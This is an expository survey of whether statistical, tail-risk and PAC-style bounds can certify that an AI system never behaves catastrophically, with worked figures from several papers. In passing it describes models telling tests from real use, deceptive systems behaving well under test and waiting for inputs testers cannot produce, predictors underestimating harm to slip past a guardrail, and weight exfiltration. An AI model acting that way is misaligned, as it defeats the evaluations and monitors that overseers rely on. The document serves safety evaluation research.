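Carmakers use two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and for the most critical functions it sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while the hardware and code work as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by design and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The unknown hazardous scenarios correspond to the rare marbles in Valiant's urn, which a sample can miss even when the PAC guarantee holds.

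## What a statistical bound on catastrophic AI behavior would need

Catastrophic behavior causes irreversible harm, so even one occurrence matters. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses the word more narrowly, for behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not. The paper gives the example of a powerful engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions. It must never suggest one that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

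Suppose a developer wants to certify before release that an AI system will not behave catastrophically in a billion uses. A statistical bound can support that claim only if five premises hold.

### Five premises

Computing the loss requires a way to detect catastrophic actions. The Alignment Research Center assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic action and almost never flags a useful assistant, but it acknowledges that it doesn't know how to build one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action. This model would have more time than the assistant had, could question the assistant and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. An imperfect detector may be enough. If it catches at least half of the catastrophic actions of every kind, their true rate is at most twice the detected rate. But if it misses one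 kind entirely, the detected rate can be zero whatever the true rate is. False alarms are also a problem, because someone has to establish that each one was false. A detector that flags one harmless action in a million will raise about 3,000 false alarms in three billion tests.

The bound on the failure rate must be far below one divided by the number of uses. To guarantee that the chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses is below 1%, the developer must show a failure rate of at most 10⁻¹¹, which takes 300 billion tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with three million failures in a billion uses.

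The tests must be representative of deployment. Users will bring projects that no tester thought of, and some will search for harmful requests with more resources than the testers had. A capable system may also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can do this. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best model they tested distinguished evaluations from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A dangerous system could also pass without this ability. If each use has a one in 100 million chance of catastrophic behavior, the developer has only a 3% chance of seeing it in three million tests, but should expect ten catastrophes in a billion uses.

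A statistical bound on catastrophic behavior would need a limit on how many copies of the assistant fail together, because the failure rate of a single copy hardly constrains this. Suppose 10,000 copies are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, the chance that 100 copies fail on the same day is practically zero. But the copies have identical weights, so one news event or widely shared prompt could affect them all, and the chance that all 10,000 fail on the same day could be as high as one in a million. Simultaneous failures may do harm that separate ones would not. To bound their probability directly, the developer would have to treat each day of the whole fleet's operation as a single example, and 300 days without a joint failure would show only that the daily chance is at most 1%.

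The guarantee must also hold before the first failure. For ordinary errors, a confidence parameter of δ = 0.05 is often acceptable because a developer who discovers that the bound was false can repair the system. For catastrophic behavior, the developer may not discover this until the catastrophe happens. The chance of certifying the system and then having a catastrophe is at most δ plus the certified failure rate times the number of uses. With δ = 0.05, this upper limit can't be lower than 5%, however low the certified rate is. Lowering δ to one in a million takes only about 4.6 times as many failure-free tests for the same certified rate, but δ doesn't include the chance that one of the other premises is false.

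### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict from a thousand tests how a language model will behave over a much larger number of uses. A test usually records only whether one answer was harmful. But a model's answers are partly random, so a query that it refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure it for every test query and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a larger deployment.

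The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The method converts each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line once the score is high enough. The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it to higher scores.

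This makes −ln p for the worst of n queries shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.0001 at the threshold for the top 1% of queries and 0.001 at the threshold for the top 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Extending the line gives a forecast for p of 0.006 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 0.02 for the worst of 100,000 and 0.05 for the worst of a million.

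The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used four models from Anthropic's Claude family and 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The table compares their method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

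| Result | Tail extrapolation | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries above a risk threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error, chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The method 75% of the time correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed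 one half.

These results are forecasts rather than bounds, because they have no confidence parameter. The method also assumes that the line stays straight. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that always produces a harmful answer, the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary queries won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and don't cover adaptive attackers. Their largest test extended over three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand queries to a billion requires six.

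Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead proposes importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model steered toward the harmful behavior.

### Estimating tail risk from a model's internals

A red team, a group of testers who search for harmful inputs, can show that a model is dangerous only by finding such an input. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example. In its illustration, a detector flags only actions that are extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect depends on a feature inside the network that is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary data are enough to estimate how often each feature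 is active, although no realistic sample would contain a catastrophe.

The center's simplest method works through the network one layer at a time. It fits a Gaussian to the distribution of a layer's activations, the numbers the layer passes on, then uses it to calculate the best-fitting Gaussian for the next layer, and so on until it reaches the detector's output. The center considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. The output is always 1, but a method that treats the two results as separate coin tosses gives that output a probability of only 50%.

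In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were sequences of independently drawn tokens, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, then picked target tokens that ranked highest with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to only 65,536 runs.

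Their main internal method splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real observations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favored the target token and corrected for the search. The recombination is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that non-Gaussian activations can bias the estimate for this reason.

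Wu and Hilton still favor more work on internal methods, because importance sampling fails when the search finds no input that produces the target output. For example, if a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a reasonable estimate of that hash's probability.

The same problem would arise with a deceptive system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a system will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its probability of acting catastrophically in testing would then be tiny but still much higher than a benign system's, which would almost never do so by accident. Testers could therefore distinguish the two even with an estimate that is wrong by several orders of magnitude. However, the system might wait for an input that testers can't produce, such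 as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later.

These methods are not close to being usable on the engineering assistant. Wu and Hilton studied single-token outputs, whereas a dangerous plan would involve long outputs and interaction with the world. None of their internal estimates has a proven error bound, so a low estimate does not guarantee a low probability.

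### Extending PAC learning to alignment

The methods above take the definition of harm as given. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, instead ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet requirements it has not seen. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning. Each requirement has its own loss function ℓ, distribution of examples D and highest acceptable loss τ, and there is a distribution T over requirements. The goal is to find a model h that minimizes

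P( average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ )

where the probability is over requirements drawn from T.

In Aligned-PAC, doing better than necessary on one requirement can't make up for violating another. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in a set of hazardous scenes. With a single average loss, slightly better predictions on ordinary roads could outweigh a much worse response to rare hazards.

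To validate a finished model, the developer draws fresh requirements from T and fresh examples for each, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer needs

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements and k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples of each

both rounded up. If the model violates more than a share ε of all requirements by more than γ, it passes with probability at most δ. The proof is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, k examples reveal a violation of more than γ at least half the time. Each requirement drawn therefore exposes such a model with probability at least ε/2, so the model passes all n with probability at most (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is at most δ.

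With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes 600 requirements with 139 examples each, or 83,400 examples in total, regardless of the model's size. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the mis-alignment gap, the difference between a model's average squared violation on all requirements and on those used in training. The estimate takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples and at most that order of new requirements. They prove that no method can do better in general by more than a constant factor.

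These margins are too large for catastrophes. The guarantee above would still hold if the assistant suggested a doomsday device in 4% of the relevant requests. Reducing γ to 10⁻⁹ would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ examples per requirement. If the threshold is zero, so that a single failure rejects the model, about 700 million would be enough. The guarantee also lets the model violate 1% of the requirements by any amount, and these may be the ones that concern catastrophes. One advantage of Aligned-PAC is that a requirement's test examples can include many cases of a hazard that is rare in use, but someone has to think of the hazard first.

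Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name two main open problems. One is how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people want. An AI system could propose them, but it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. The other is determining when success on the training requirements extends to unseen ones. A union bound answers this for a finite class of models, but the known complexity measures for large networks are often too loose even in ordinary learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also offer a training method that repeatedly increases the weight of requirements the model violates, then picks at random among the resulting models. This method covers only the known requirements and assumes that every round of training comes close to the best possible result. How to achieve this in practice is also an open problem.

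In 2024, Frédéric Berdoz and Roger Wattenhofer extended PAC terminology to the question of whether an AI agent could safely run a government. They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, with high probability, the social welfare it achieves is close to the best achievable. They derive a sufficient condition for such policies to exist, which requires an accurate model of how actions affect society. Because this condition is hard to satisfy, they also define a weaker goal, a safe policy that avoids destructive actions, and propose a way to restrict any agent to actions verified as safe. Verification also requires reliable predictions of what actions will do, and unprecedented actions, whose effects are hardest to predict, may be the most dangerous.

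### Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

A guarantee can also concern the training process instead of a finished model. Bengio and colleagues study a predictor that answers questions about the world with probabilities. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". They call the predictor disinterested because its training never rewards an answer for the effects it has. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would make a specified harmful event too much more likely than giving no answer would. The event could be the system copying its weights to an outside server.

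The predictor itself can defeat this guardrail by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its use would raise the odds of the harmful event beyond a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands of similar training loss and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, under the distribution of networks with random initial weights. C limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. The proof averages over the bands. If R were one in a billion and training could increase the share at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

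But the theorem does not show that R or C is small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R should be small because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and random errors are rarely coordinated. They also argue that C should be small because training uses no signal about consequences, so it can favor dangerous predictors only by accident.

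The argument about coordination is weaker if one internal cause can produce the whole pattern. A single feature that lowers the estimated harm of anything involving a certain technology would affect thousands of answers at once, and training might strengthen it for reasons unrelated to harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever the cause, the errors must still form a structured pattern that is rare within its band. Tests could refute this by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but confirming it is hard because tests can miss rare failures.

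The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the training data, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that misses it counts as safe. The theorem does not cover misuse, adversarial queries or interactions among several predictors. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues state what processing the training data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it.

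### The dispute over learning theory for advanced AI

Kosoy's delegative agent, which hands risky actions to an advisor, is part of a broader learning-theoretic agenda that she first published in 2018. Its goal is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents in which one can state and prove that an agent serves its user's goals, typically as a regret bound. The best argument for this approach is that if an error could be irreversible, developers can't use trial and error to learn which safety properties survive as systems become more capable. A theorem that covers every agent of a given kind would also apply to the more capable ones. When a standard assumption fails, such as the absence of traps, the approach is to prove results under a weaker one.

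In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that when a deployed system behaves badly, the likely cause is a difference between its training and deployment environments, since the developer presumably would not have deployed a system that behaved badly in training. He gives the example of a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. He also treats deceptive alignment as a failure to generalize, in which a system's good behavior under supervision does not carry over to unsupervised situations. This view does not require identifying the system's true goal, which nobody can observe directly. Since no training set covers every situation, Plaut wants systems to detect unfamiliar conditions and then act cautiously or ask for help.

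Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a weak point. Plaut and his collaborators tested it on CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor when it seemed uncertain. Several established detection methods did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking at random moments during play was one of the two best methods, but Plaut points out that it works only because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm in this game. He answers the objection that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty by saying that his approach is meant to shape an agent during training, not to catch one that is already misaligned. A bound on catastrophic behavior would also have to cover two problems he excludes: failures that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and harm from the interaction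 of agents that are each safe alone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute lists learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project, a fund announced in 2025. This shows interest in the field but is not evidence that the field's methods will work.

Critics object that the assumptions fail where a guarantee is most needed. A bound for a fixed distribution is most reliable for familiar tasks, where failures are visible and often fixable. An advanced system creates new situations by acting, attracts attackers who adapt, and may respond to being tested. These are all distribution shifts, so the training data can't show how the system will behave. The Alignment Research Center, which works on tail-risk estimates, concedes that distribution shift might make them highly uninformative about catastrophes in practice. Kosoy and Plaut respond by changing the assumptions, but their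 guarantees then depend on a trustworthy advisor or a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations.

Another objection is that no program can decide for every AI model whether it satisfies a given alignment condition. Gabriel Melo and colleagues argued this in 2025 using Rice's theorem, a classic result about the limits of computation. Their argument assumes that the model may be any program, including one that never stops. A network of fixed size that produces at most a fixed number of tokens always stops, so in principle one could check it on every possible input, though this would take far too long. Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build models from components with proven properties and require the models to halt.

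Also in 2025, Aran Nayebi proved lower bounds on how much people and AI agents must communicate to agree on many objectives. With too many objectives or agents, the required communication becomes unmanageable. This result counts against trying to encode all human values, but not against testing for one specified harm.

The Alignment Research Center points out that accurately estimating the probability that a program outputs 1 on a random input is at least NP-hard. An efficient method for doing so would also efficiently solve many problems that most researchers believe have no efficient solution. Random sampling is efficient, but it estimates the probability only to within a fixed error such as 0.01. The hard part is distinguishing a probability of zero from one that is extremely small but positive, and a bound on catastrophic behavior has to do something close to that.

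The center's reply uses logical formulas made of many clauses, each of which fails for one in eight assignments of its three variables. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses can be infeasible. But for a random formula with 100 clauses, a sensible estimate of the share of assignments that satisfy it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate would be far too low if a training process selected the formula because many assignments satisfy it, but the training process would contain the information needed to correct it. The center therefore hopes to build an estimate in parallel with training, starting from a random network and using everything that shaped the model. It has not yet shown how to do this for a real network.
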